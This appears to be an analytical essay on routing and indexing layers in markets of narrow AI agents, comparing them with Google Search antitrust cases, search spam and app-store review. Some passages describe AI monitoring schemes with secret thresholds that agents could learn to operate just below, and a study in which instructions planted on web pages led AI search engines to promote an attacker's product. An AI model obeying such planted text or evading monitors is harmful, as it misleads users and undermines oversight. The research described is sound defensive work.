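# Routing and Indexing Layers as a Point of Control in Markets of Narrow AI Agents

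## What routers and indexes do, and why they could be a point of control

A routing layer is the software between a request and the AI systems that might answer it. Its two main parts are an index (or registry), which is a searchable list describing the available agents, tools or skills, and a router, which decides which of them handles each request. The layer matters most in a market of narrow agents, meaning AI systems that companies build or sell to do one kind of task, such as booking flights or checking contracts. Users could not know every agent on offer, so most requests would go through an index and a router that someone else operates. That operator could keep dangerous agents off the list, but it could also exclude competitors.

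### Many narrow systems or one general one

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a model of superintelligence called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, AI developers build up a stock of services, each performing a bounded task, until the stock covers everything a general intelligence could do, including developing new services. Most early writing on the risks of advanced AI had instead pictured a superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals.

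Drexler argues from the division of labour. Companies can do things that no individual can, because their chemists, accountants and engineers learn separately and know different things. Little in organic chemistry helps with financial management, so a system that merged the two would have to reproduce that division internally, where nobody could inspect it. He also points to a translation network that was trained as one system but learned to send fragments of sentences to a few specialised networks among thousands of small ones.

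A router then has to match tasks to services. Drexler suggested representing both as points in a space with many dimensions, with each task placed near the services suited to it, so that the router can find those services by looking up the task's nearest neighbours. By 2019, one algorithm could already find the 100 nearest items among more than ten million in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

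In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) accepted that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that this arrangement would last. His central objection is that a powerful service is hard to make safe on its own, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are hard to divide among services. To write his critique, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. Services that need the same faculties would also be more efficient if merged.

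Another of Ngo's objections applies directly to routers. Combining modules to do unfamiliar tasks requires a broad understanding of the world, so the service that allocates work to the others may need long-range planning and may not be bounded as they are. If that overseer has goals, it can use the other services to pursue them. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. Their disagreement would then be about whether a system of separate services can keep up with a unified one.

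*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) revived the distributed picture as the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. On this hypothesis, it may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example of a financial report, one agent gathers news and filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes trends, and an orchestrator assigns the work and writes the summary. They argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so cheaper specialists find buyers, and progress comes to depend on the routers that direct them. A better orchestrator could even suddenly make the network much more capable.

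Part of that case is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models failed at software tasks longer than about three hours, but the best models now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument from cost does not depend on that limit.

Their proposed safeguards come in four layers:

- **Market design.** Each agent has a cryptographic identity, tied to a legal owner and registered in a central directory, as a condition of entry. Reputation scores limit what it may do, deposits are forfeit after harmful conduct, tamper-proof logs allow audits, and circuit breakers slow or halt trading when activity looks abnormal.
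- **Baseline agent safety.** Agents need certificates of resistance to attack and a reliable means of shutdown.
- **Monitoring and oversight.** Automated systems watch the whole network and independent human overseers can intervene. Some thresholds stay secret, since agents would otherwise learn to operate just below them.
- **Regulation.** This covers liability, insurance, common standards and limits on how much power any one agent or orchestrator may gather.

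The scheme is a proposal with no experiments behind it, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of its measures still need developing. It relies on the layers failing independently, yet identity, reputation and certification would all plausibly run through the same directory. The researchers acknowledge that whoever captured the central infrastructure could switch the safeguards off or turn them into weapons.

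In late 2026 the strongest AI systems are general models that call on tools, apps and skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a task. Anthropic, for instance, sells the same model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, for coding, finance and the sciences. Today's routers therefore choose among tools, apps and skills as often as among agents, and the router is often the general model itself. Ngo was more accurate about the models, while Drexler was more accurate about the tools, apps and skills around them.

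*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) shows why the two forms coexist. Li took teams of cooperating agents and rewrote each agent as a skill for a single model. On three benchmarks of mathematics, coding and question answering, the single model was about as accurate as the team and used 54% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. But the conversion works only if all the agents run on the same model and hold no private information. Agents from competing companies, with their own data, usually wouldn't meet these conditions, so routing between them is still necessary.

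### How a request reaches an agent

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a cheap flight to Lisbon. Write *q* for the request, *C* for the set of listed agents and *d(a)* for the description of agent *a*. The router applies a scoring rule *s* and picks

*a\** = the agent *a* in *C* with the highest score *s(q, d(a))*.

Real systems add steps around this rule, and the operator has a lever at each of them.

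Admission determines which agents are in *C*. It is the bluntest form of control, because an unlisted agent has no score. An operator can require proof of identity, scan the code, charge a fee or exclude a rival. Admission can also be temporary. *Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) describes a platform on which an agent's registration expires unless renewed, and an operator with such a system could repeat its checks at each renewal.

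Listing an agent also fixes its description, which usually comes from the supplier. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) discusses the resulting risk of capability spoofing, in which an agent declares abilities it does not have. Some directories attach a cryptographic fingerprint to each description to make changes detectable, but this does not verify that the description is true.

Retrieval cuts the catalogue to a shortlist, often by the nearest-neighbour search that Drexler described. The operator decides how long the shortlist is and which text the search covers. If a model makes the final choice, a longer shortlist can make it less accurate. Li varied the number of skills from 5 to 200 and found that the model picked the right one with steady accuracy up to a certain number, after which accuracy fell sharply, especially where skills resembled each other. Sorting the skills into categories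 and choosing in stages recovered much of the loss. Li ran the efficiency tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may well cope with larger libraries, but somebody still has to draw up the categories.

Ranking orders the shortlist, and the operator controls *s* at this step. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a search index for agents that would rank sources by relevance, provenance, degree of supervision and terms of access, instead of the popularity signals that ordinary web search uses. An operator could also add a bonus for agents that pay, or for its own. Ranking one's own products above rivals' for reasons other than merit is called self-preferencing, and it is hard for outsiders to detect because they can see only the resulting order.

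Suppliers also have some control here, because they write *d(a)*. If the score depends only on the description, a supplier can game the score and win more requests by rewriting the text without changing the product.

How much room there is for gaming depends on how well agents' descriptions track their performance. Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentSearchBench*. They collected 9,759 real agents from public platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store and ran shortlisted agents on nearly 3,000 tasks. A language model graded the results, and its grades agreed with human judges about 97% of the time. They then tested search methods that match requests to agents' documentation. On concrete tasks, the best method returned agents that could do the job in an average of 38% of the first five places. On broadly worded goals, the best figure was 23%.

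An obvious remedy is to test the agents before ranking them. Wu and colleagues did so with short questions, and the changes were small, though they call the improvement substantial. For three of the four ranking models, the quality of the top five places rose by less than 2%, and for the fourth it fell by nearly 3%.

Selection is the final choice, by a person or a model, among the options returned. Many users never actively choose, so they get the default option. A router can also decline to call any agent. *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a router with four possible actions: call one agent, plan a sequence of several, answer directly, or stop the request on grounds of safety or authorisation. It runs on models small enough for a user's own equipment, so a router need not belong to a large platform. But it can pick only from the registry it can reach, so whoever controls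 admission to that registry influences every router that relies on it.

Dispatch sends the winning agent the request, along with data and permissions. The operator can log the exchange, take a commission, narrow the permissions or cut the agent off partway. In six tests on Nexus, an agent read a file with permission, the testers revoked the permission, and the system blocked the agent's next attempt to write.

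Common standards do little of this policing, so it falls to whoever runs the index or the router. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists weak built-in governance as MCP's main limit, and weak validation across vendors as one of the main limits of skills.

### Coverage, sensitivity and power

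An example with invented numbers illustrates how much harm such checks could prevent. Suppose users make 10,000 requests, of which 200 would go to unsafe agents. The routing layer has 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of requests pass through it. The rest bypass it, for example when users reach an agent by a direct link or through another index. The layer's safety check has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that it flags 60% of the unsafe agents it examines, weighted by the requests they would receive. The operator blocks every agent the check flags.

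Of the 200 unsafe requests, 180 pass through the layer, and the check stops 108 of those. The 72 it misses and the 20 that bypass it still reach an unsafe agent:

200 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 92.

Because the two rates multiply, a weakness in either one limits the whole.

| Coverage | Sensitivity | Unsafe requests that get through, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 92 |
| 90% | 100% | 20 |
| 100% | 60% | 80 |
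| 50% | 90% | 110 |
| 50% | 60% | 140 |

*(All figures invented for illustration.)*

A mediocre safety check on nearly all traffic works better than an excellent one on half of it, so anyone who wants a routing layer to enforce safety has a reason to want it to handle a large share of traffic.

But coverage also gives the operator power over suppliers. If 90% of requests pass through one layer, a typical supplier could lose up to 90% of its business if the operator removes it, whether for a security flaw or a commercial dispute. The supplier loses less if its customers can easily reach it another way, or if it already uses several competing layers at once (multihoming). Unsafe suppliers have the same options, so an agent that one index rejects can move to another with laxer checks.

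The calculation leaves out how suppliers might respond. A supplier of malicious agents has a strong incentive to steer users around the layer and to rewrite its product until it passes the check. If such efforts cut coverage of the unsafe requests to 70% and sensitivity to 40%, then 144 of the 200 get through, even though the layer still carries 90% of overall traffic. Suppliers could also raise the starting figure of 200 by gaming the ranking.

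The sum also leaves out the safe agents that the check wrongly blocks. In the same example, 8,820 safe requests pass through the layer. If the check wrongly stops 2% of them, it blocks about 176, more than the 108 unsafe requests it catches. Cheng and colleagues found a version of this problem when they tested routers on 400 requests. A general-purpose model with the agents set up as ordinary tools stopped every request it should have, but only 24% of its stops were correct. Their own router, using a model of the same size and family, caught them all with no false alarms, though they had built the test set themselves.

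### Platforms with two sides

Economists would call a routing layer for agents a two-sided market, meaning a platform that serves two groups, here users and suppliers, each of which gains when the other grows. A layer with more agents attracts more users, which in turn attracts more suppliers, so a layer that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Platforms often charge one side little or nothing and earn their money from the other.

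The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 places special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. A gatekeeper may not favour its own services in rankings, must let businesses promote offers to customers outside the platform, and must let users change certain defaults and remove most preinstalled apps. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

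The same three questions apply to search engines, app stores and AI assistants. Can the layer enforce safety, given its coverage and the share of bad items its checks catch? Does it concentrate power, leaving suppliers with nowhere else to go if the operator demotes or removes them? And can suppliers game it, winning requests by changing how they appear to the layer without improving what they sell?

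## Google Search: ranking, default placement and spam

Web search is the longest-running routing layer on the internet. Google's software follows links from page to page, copies what it finds into an index, and ranks the pages for each query. Website owners do not have to apply to be included, so Google exercises most of its control through ranking. The user then chooses a result by clicking on it. Increasingly, Google also writes an answer itself, in AI Overviews (summaries above the results) and AI Mode (a version of search that works like a chatbot).

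Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide. Microsoft's Bing also indexes most websites for free, so these suppliers multihome automatically. They gain little from this because few of their customers use any search engine other than Google.

### Paid defaults and the American case

The United States sued Google in 2020 over how it had kept that share. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. His ruling depended on Google's agreements to pay browser developers such as Apple and Mozilla, phone makers such as Samsung and wireless carriers such as Verizon to make it the default search engine. The California Lawyers Association explains that these agreements were exclusive in law or in effect, and that they closed the main distribution channels to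 rivals such as Bing and DuckDuckGo. The agreements cost Google about $26 billion a year.

Search engines improve with use, because clicks show which results people wanted. By keeping most of the queries, Google also kept most of this evidence, and advertising income from those queries helped pay for the next contracts for default placement. In his 2024 ruling, Mehta found that about half of US queries went through defaults covered by the contracts, and roughly another fifth through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, Google's own browser. He also found that on Microsoft's browser, Edge, where Bing is the default, about 80% of searches went to Bing, far above its share elsewhere. This comparison probably overstates the effect of defaults, since people who dislike Bing may avoid Edge.

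In his September 2025 remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) described the contracted defaults as the most efficient channels for distributing a search engine. He still let Google pay for them, because he feared that a ban would badly hurt the companies that depend on the payments. He prohibited exclusive contracts but refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android. Google must also give "qualified competitors" parts of its search index and its data on how users interact with results, at marginal cost, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary, *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v. Google search case*. Google does not have to share its advertising data.

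AI assistants affected the outcome in two ways. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google Assistant and the Gemini app as well as Search and Chrome, so Google may not use the contracts that won it the search market to keep rival assistants off phones. Their arrival also made the judge more cautious. Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", because companies with hundreds of billions of dollars behind them were now building products that threatened traditional search (quoted in Cloudwards, *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*). He added that he would reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover. The final judgment followed in December 2025. According to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), it runs for six years and limits default contracts to one year, so that rivals can bid for each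 placement annually.

The obvious weakness is that Google can still outbid rivals every year. Sharma (2025), in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough*, objected that Google can go on buying the default position for both its search engine and its AI services, and noted that the judge himself expected distributors to keep choosing Google. The main dispute is whether they choose it for the money or for the product.

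Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly but reverse the decision on payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argued in October that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google argues that it won the contracts by competing on the merits, which antitrust law never forbids. The two sides asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, and are still disputing in the lower court how to carry out the remedies.

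### Habit, inattention and quality

Google has long said that people use it because it is better and that competition is "only a click away". Mehta accepted part of this argument, finding that Google had the best search engine on the market. But a company with the best product can still owe some of its market share to defaults, and until recently nobody had measured how much.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. Apart from a control group, the researchers assigned people at random to three treatments:

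- **Active choice.** Participants had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and received help in setting it. Only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing.
- **Paid switching.** Most of this group could earn $10 by using the other engine for two weeks, after which they had to make an active choice, with no money attached. Of the Google users, 58% accepted. A third of those who had switched then chose to keep Bing.
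- **Changed default.** Participants could earn $10 by changing their default for just two days. Nobody reminded them to change it back. Of the Google users, 81% accepted, and of those, 46% were still on Bing two months later.

Few people in the active-choice group switched to Bing, which suggests that the effort of changing a setting was not what kept people on Google. Using Bing for two weeks made much more difference. About 19% of the Google users who got the $10 offer ended up choosing Bing freely (calculated by multiplying the rates in the second group), against 1.2% of those who chose without having tried it. Two thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected. Bing users who tried Google learned almost nothing new about it.

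Inattention explains much of the third result. Of the users who kept Bing after the two days, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. In the researchers' model, about a third of users never pay attention to their default, whichever engine it is.

Preferences also varied more than Google's market share would suggest. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, so many hardly cared which search engine they used. But a sizeable minority strongly preferred Google, since Bing's share reached only 74% even at $25.

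The test of quality was the least conclusive. For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. They noticed that the results were worse, yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. Chance could explain that fall, though the true fall could be as large as 9 points. Google's internal experiments, which came out at the trial, similarly suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing significant revenue. This evidence counts against the claim that quality keeps people using a search engine from day to day, although a reputation for quality may last long after the quality drops.

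Allcott and colleagues then used their model to simulate several policies for the US desktop market, where they put Bing's starting share at 11%.

| Policy | Effect on market shares | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality | Bing rises from 11% to 24% | Gain of $6 per person a year |
| Choice screen when a user installs Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Modest gain |
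| Bing as the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 per person a year |
| Bing as the first default, with a choice screen later | Google loses 15 points | Almost no change |
| Give Bing Google's data on queries and clicks | Almost no change | Almost no change |

These estimates support Google's claim that most people prefer it, since it would keep about three quarters of the market even without any of the frictions. But the frictions roughly halve its main rival's share, mainly by keeping people from ever trying that rival.

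The last row of the table suggests that the American remedies may have limited effect, because they rely heavily on shared data. The researchers used Bing's internal logs to estimate that Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing users click a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of the work speculative. They also found that each extra query improves an engine less than the one before, so a new entrant with little data could gain more than Bing would.

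The experiment left out phones, where people may well be more likely to keep the default, and its paid survey-takers were richer and better educated than the average American. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google.

### Ranking rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union has also pursued Google over defaults. In *Google Android* (2026), decided in July, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion over the terms on which phone makers pre-installed Google Search. But the European cases have dealt with ranking more than the American one has.

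The first of them concerned comparison-shopping sites, which list a product's prices at different shops. From 2008 Google placed its own comparison service in a box at or near the top of its results. It also applied algorithms that demoted rival comparison sites, so that even the best-placed rival appeared on average on the fourth page. Google's service was exempt from those algorithms. The European Commission found that after particular demotions, traffic from Google to some rivals dropped suddenly by 85% in Britain, 92% in Germany and 80% in France. Traffic to Google's service in Britain grew 45-fold over the whole period. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

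Google argued that shoppers had been moving to Amazon and that the comparison sites would have declined anyway, but a gradual move to Amazon does not easily explain a sudden drop after a demotion. There is also experimental evidence that position alone affects clicks. *An engine not a camera* (2024), a study motivated by the Google Shopping case, used a browser extension to rearrange real search results at random, for example by swapping the first and third. It found a significant effect on clicks at both Google and Bing, even though the pages themselves stayed the same.

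The Commission brought its second case under the Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preferencing. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that on July 23, 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million in this case and gave it 60 days to comply. The rest of the €890 million was for restrictions in Google's app store. The trade publication PPC Land reviewed the full 153-page decision in *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. The nine services include shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and a solitaire game that appears when someone searches for one.

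For each service, the Commission asked whether Google offers something distinct from search and shows it in the results, whether other companies offer something similar that Google also ranks, and whether Google gives its own version more prominence. A box that lets people filter and compare hotel prices counts as a distinct service because it does more than find web pages. A panel that Google fills from a fixed group of data suppliers also counts. Prominence includes pictures, size and interactive features as well as position.

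The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had suffered harm. When Google complained about this, the Commission replied that the Act does not require such proof. This case took 28 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine, while the shopping case took more than six years. The penalty is also much smaller, at about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Act allows up to 10%. The order to change the results page matters more to Google's rivals than the penalty does.

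Google redesigned its European search results in September. For searches such as hotels, they now show one specialised search service prominently and two more with less detail, according to exchange4media's *Google revamps Search in Europe, warns of lower quality* (2026). Google has also added separate units for suppliers such as hotels and airlines. It told Reuters that this was the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history, according to Schwartz's *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality* (2026). The complaint has some merit, since a hotel box with live prices is useful and some users will miss it. But every figure behind the warning comes from Google, as Stanciuc noted in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (2026). The old problem also remains in a new form, because someone still has to decide which rival gets the prominent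 place.

The decision does not cover AI-written answers. Google has proposed ways of applying the same principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the Commission says talks are continuing. PPC Land argues that the decision's reasoning would easily extend to these features, since the Commission judges a feature by what it does and where its content comes from. Separately, the Commission ordered Google in July 2026 to share search data with rivals. Google has appealed, as Euronews reported in *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

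Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) regulates how Google ranks all businesses, whether or not they compete with Google. Since June 2026, Google has had to rank results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" and tell businesses more about how ranking works (Deccan Chronicle, *UK Introduces New Rules to Ensure Fairness in Google Search*, 2026). It must also give notice before significant ranking changes, and the rule explicitly covers AI Overviews (Southern, *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*, 2026). Another requirement, introduced earlier in June, lets publishers keep their content out of Google's AI features.

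The CMA is also considering rules on defaults. In September the CMA (2026) published revised proposals to help people choose a search provider on Android phones and in Chrome. It released the responses in October and has not yet decided. If the Allcott experiment's results apply here, a choice screen alone would change little, and one shown after people had used another engine for some time would change more.

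### Search spam

Businesses have gamed web search for as long as it has sent them customers. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of making pages rank higher. Some of it is harmless, such as giving a page a clear title. SEO is spam when it raises a page's rank without making the page more useful to the reader.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) reports on 7,392 searches for product reviews, run repeatedly for a year on Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. Most of the reviews in the search results used affiliate links, which earn a commission when a reader follows them and buys something, although only a small share of product reviews on the web use them. Higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimised for search engines, carried more affiliate links and showed signs of poorer writing.

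In the same study, each update to the search engines' rules removed some spam, but in most cases the effect soon wore off as spammers adjusted. Google improved somewhat over the year. The study covers only product reviews, which attract spam because they make money, so it cannot support the claim in its title about Google as a whole.

Google made its largest recent change in March 2024, just after that study. It banned mass-producing pages, by hand or with AI, to manipulate rankings. It also banned buying expired web addresses to exploit their old reputation, and renting space on a trusted site, such as a newspaper's, to fill with unrelated commercial pages. Google later reported 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in its results, but did not publish the data behind that figure.

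By then AI had made text almost free to produce. The marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language articles and estimated that about half of newly published ones were machine-written. Its companion study found that only about 14% of the articles ranking in Google's results were machine-written. Either Google was filtering out much of the machine-written text, or those pages had not earned the links and reputation that help pages rank. AI authorship is a poor measure of spam, because detectors make mistakes, many useful pages now contain some AI text, and people wrote plenty of spam before language models existed.

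Fighting spam has brought Google into conflict with regulators. Publishers objected that its rule on rented space demoted legitimate commercial content and cost them income, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into the rule. Demoting a page can be a defence against manipulation or an abuse of dominance, depending on whether the page deserved it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Britain's rule on notice involves a similar trade-off, because honest businesses need warning of a ranking change but a detailed warning would help spammers prepare.

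### Influencing AI-written answers

When a search engine writes the answer itself, a business wants the model to cite or recommend it. The techniques for this are called generative engine optimisation (GEO), a term Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues coined in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). They gave a model the top web pages for a query, rewrote one page in various ways, and measured how much of the answer then drew on that page, giving more weight to sentences near the start of the answer. Adding quotations, statistics and citations raised a page's visibility by up to about 40%. Stuffing it with keywords, an old SEO trick, did little or nothing.

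Many marketers now sell services based on findings like these, but in a larger test, most of the main techniques had little or no effect. *C-SEO Bench* (2025), by Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, tested them across several subject areas, on both product recommendations and ordinary questions. Moving a page higher in the list of sources given to the model, which is what traditional SEO tries to do, worked far better. The study also varied how many competing pages used the same technique, which the earlier work had not done. The gains shrank as more pages used it, as one would expect when the number of recommendations is fixed.

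In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr planted instructions on web pages telling a model to recommend the attacker's product and discredit its rivals. This worked on the live versions of Bing's AI search and of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Every seller had a reason to do it, but when several did, the answers got worse for everyone. The companies have since trained newer models to resist hidden instructions, so the same text might fail today.

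A false web page can be enough to change an AI's answer when no other page contradicts it. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented championship as evidence. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the page's claims, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The test had no control condition, and it used a question that no other web page had tried to answer. Manipulating the answer to a question about the best running shoes would have been much harder.

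Buyers of GEO services also have trouble telling whether the services worked. Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro reported in January 2026 that about 600 volunteers had given AI tools the same 12 requests for recommendations nearly 3,000 times. The chance of getting the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100. A company that checks once before and once after a rewrite could easily mistake this variation for success.

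### What Google removes, demotes and warns about

Google removes pages from its results mainly when the law requires it or when someone with a legal right asks. Copyright holders make by far the most requests, and by late 2024 they had reported more than 10 billion web addresses. Under a 2014 ruling of the Court of Justice, Europeans can also ask Google to remove outdated or irrelevant pages about themselves. Google then hides the page only from searches for that person's name, so it can still appear for other queries.

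When a site attracts many valid copyright complaints, Google demotes the whole site rather than acting only on individual pages. *How Google Fights Piracy*, Google's own account of these policies, estimates that a demoted site loses about 90% of its visitors from Google Search. The Commission found a similar loss for the comparison-shopping sites, so demotion reduces a competitor's search traffic about as much as a pirate site's.

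But a page that Google delists stays on its owner's server, where anyone with the address can open it, and other search engines, social media and private messages may still lead people there. Google's estimate covers only visits from its own results. A site with loyal users may lose a far smaller share of its total visitors than that, while one that depends on strangers finding it could lose nearly all of them.

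Safe Browsing, Google's system against malware and phishing (fake pages that steal passwords), avoids much of this problem because it does not depend on the search results. Chrome, Firefox and Safari check its list of dangerous sites before they open a page, so it also works on links that people reach without searching, such as those in emails. The warnings are fairly effective. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that people ignored fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing.

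Delay is the main weakness. In *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), Oest, Zhang and colleagues followed phishing attacks from start to finish and found that the average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Security services detected it about nine hours after the first visit. Google used to update its list of unsafe sites on users' devices every 30 to 60 minutes. In 2024 it began checking sites in real time because, by its count, the average malicious site now existed for less than 10 minutes. It expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts.

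## Apple's App Store and Google Play: review before listing

Mobile app stores control what they list far more tightly than web search engines do. Apple and Google check each app against published rules before it appears in the App Store or in Google Play, the main store on Android phones.

Apple's App Store is harder to avoid than Google Play. On an iPhone, it is the only ordinary source of apps, except where the law makes Apple allow others, as in the European Union. Android users can also install apps from other stores, websites or files (sideloading). Comparing the two gives some idea of how much more control a store has when it is hard to avoid, although the phones and their users differ in other ways too.

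### How App Review works

Apple's process, App Review, starts with the developer, who must join Apple's developer programme, prove their identity, pay a yearly fee and obtain a certificate for signing code before offering iPhone apps. A digital signature ties software to its maker and exposes any later alteration. iPhones run only software with a signature that Apple accepts, so Apple can control what runs on them independently of the store.

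The developer then uploads the app, with a test account if reviewers need to log in. Automated tools look for malicious patterns, compare the app with existing ones and flag suspicious changes in updates. A human reviewer also checks the app against guidelines on privacy, payments and content as well as security. Apple said in 2021 that it reviewed 73% of apps within 24 hours (MacRumors, 2021).

When Apple rejects an app, it gives a reason. The developer can then fix the problem and resubmit, ask for clarification, book an appointment or appeal to a review board, according to Apple's *App Review*. After approval, Apple can still remove an app from the store, which stops new downloads, or revoke a signing certificate, which can stop copies already on people's phones from opening.

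Companies can use a special Apple certificate to distribute internal apps to their employees without App Review. Facebook used its certificate to distribute an app that paid members of the public for detailed data about their phone use. Apple revoked the certificate in January 2019, which also stopped Facebook's internal iPhone apps from working.

Google Play works in a similar way. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, uses AI models to help its human reviewers, and rechecks apps after publication. OpenAI now reviews plug-ins for ChatGPT before listing them, too.

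### What review catches and what it misses

Apple rejected over 2 million of the 9.1 million apps and updates that developers submitted in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). It cited privacy violations in 443,000 submissions, and another 371,000 were spam, copied other apps or misled users. Apple also closed 193,000 developer accounts over suspected fraud.

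These figures leave out the bad apps that Apple missed, so they are compatible with a sensitivity of 99% or 50%. Google's totals are just as hard to interpret. It blocked 1.75 million rule-breaking apps in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024 (Google, 2025), and bans of developer accounts fell from 158,000 to 80,000. Google credits its defences with discouraging bad developers, but the declines could also mean that its review misses more bad apps.

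Apple reports that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and then changed to commit fraud. Apps often load content from the developer's server, so a developer can show the reviewer one thing and users another without submitting an update. Scanners for AI agents' skills face the same problem.

In 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that a man had lost bitcoin worth about $600,000 to an App Store app that posed as the companion to his Trezor, a device for storing cryptocurrency. Apple said the developer had submitted the app as a tool for encrypting files and later turned it into a wallet. The newspaper also examined the 1,000 highest-grossing apps in the store and judged nearly 2% of them to be scams. Apple had earned commission on sales from those apps.

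Internal doubts about App Review became public in 2021, when Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, took Apple to trial over its control of iPhone apps. The head of an Apple anti-fraud team had compared App Review to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight". Emails showed that in 2015 about 128 million people had downloaded apps infected with the XcodeGhost malware. Most of the developers had infected their apps unwittingly, by using a tampered copy of Apple's programming tool.

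At the time of the trial, Apple had about 500 reviewers for about 100,000 submissions a week, or 40 per reviewer per working day. By 2025 the average had risen to 175,000 submissions a week. Apple says AI now helps its reviewers handle the volume.

Malware still gets into both stores. In February 2025 the security company Kaspersky found apps in both, including a food-delivery app, that searched people's photos for the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Later that year another security company, Zscaler, counted 239 malicious apps on Google Play with a combined 42 million downloads. But these cases cannot show how often review fails, because nobody knows how many attempts it stopped. They also cannot show whether people would be safer getting apps elsewhere.

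### How unwanted apps reach Android phones

Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, came closer to answering the second question by looking at phones instead of stores. They used a security company's records from 12 million Android phones between June and September 2019. The records often showed which app had installed another. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it, so the category includes both malware and nuisances such as aggressive advertising software. Over the four months, 18% of the phones encountered at least one unwanted app.

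The table covers the 412 million installs for which the researchers could best identify the installer. The last column shows each channel's share of unwanted installs divided by its share of all installs, so 1 is average.

| Channel | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of distinct app files | Unwanted installs relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 0.8 |
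| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 1.8 |
| Restored backups | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Package installers (mostly files opened by hand) | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | about 15 |
| Software preloaded by phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | about 15 |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% | unclear |

Google Play delivered two thirds of the unwanted installs because it delivered nearly nine tenths of all installs. An install from Play was still less likely than average to be unwanted.

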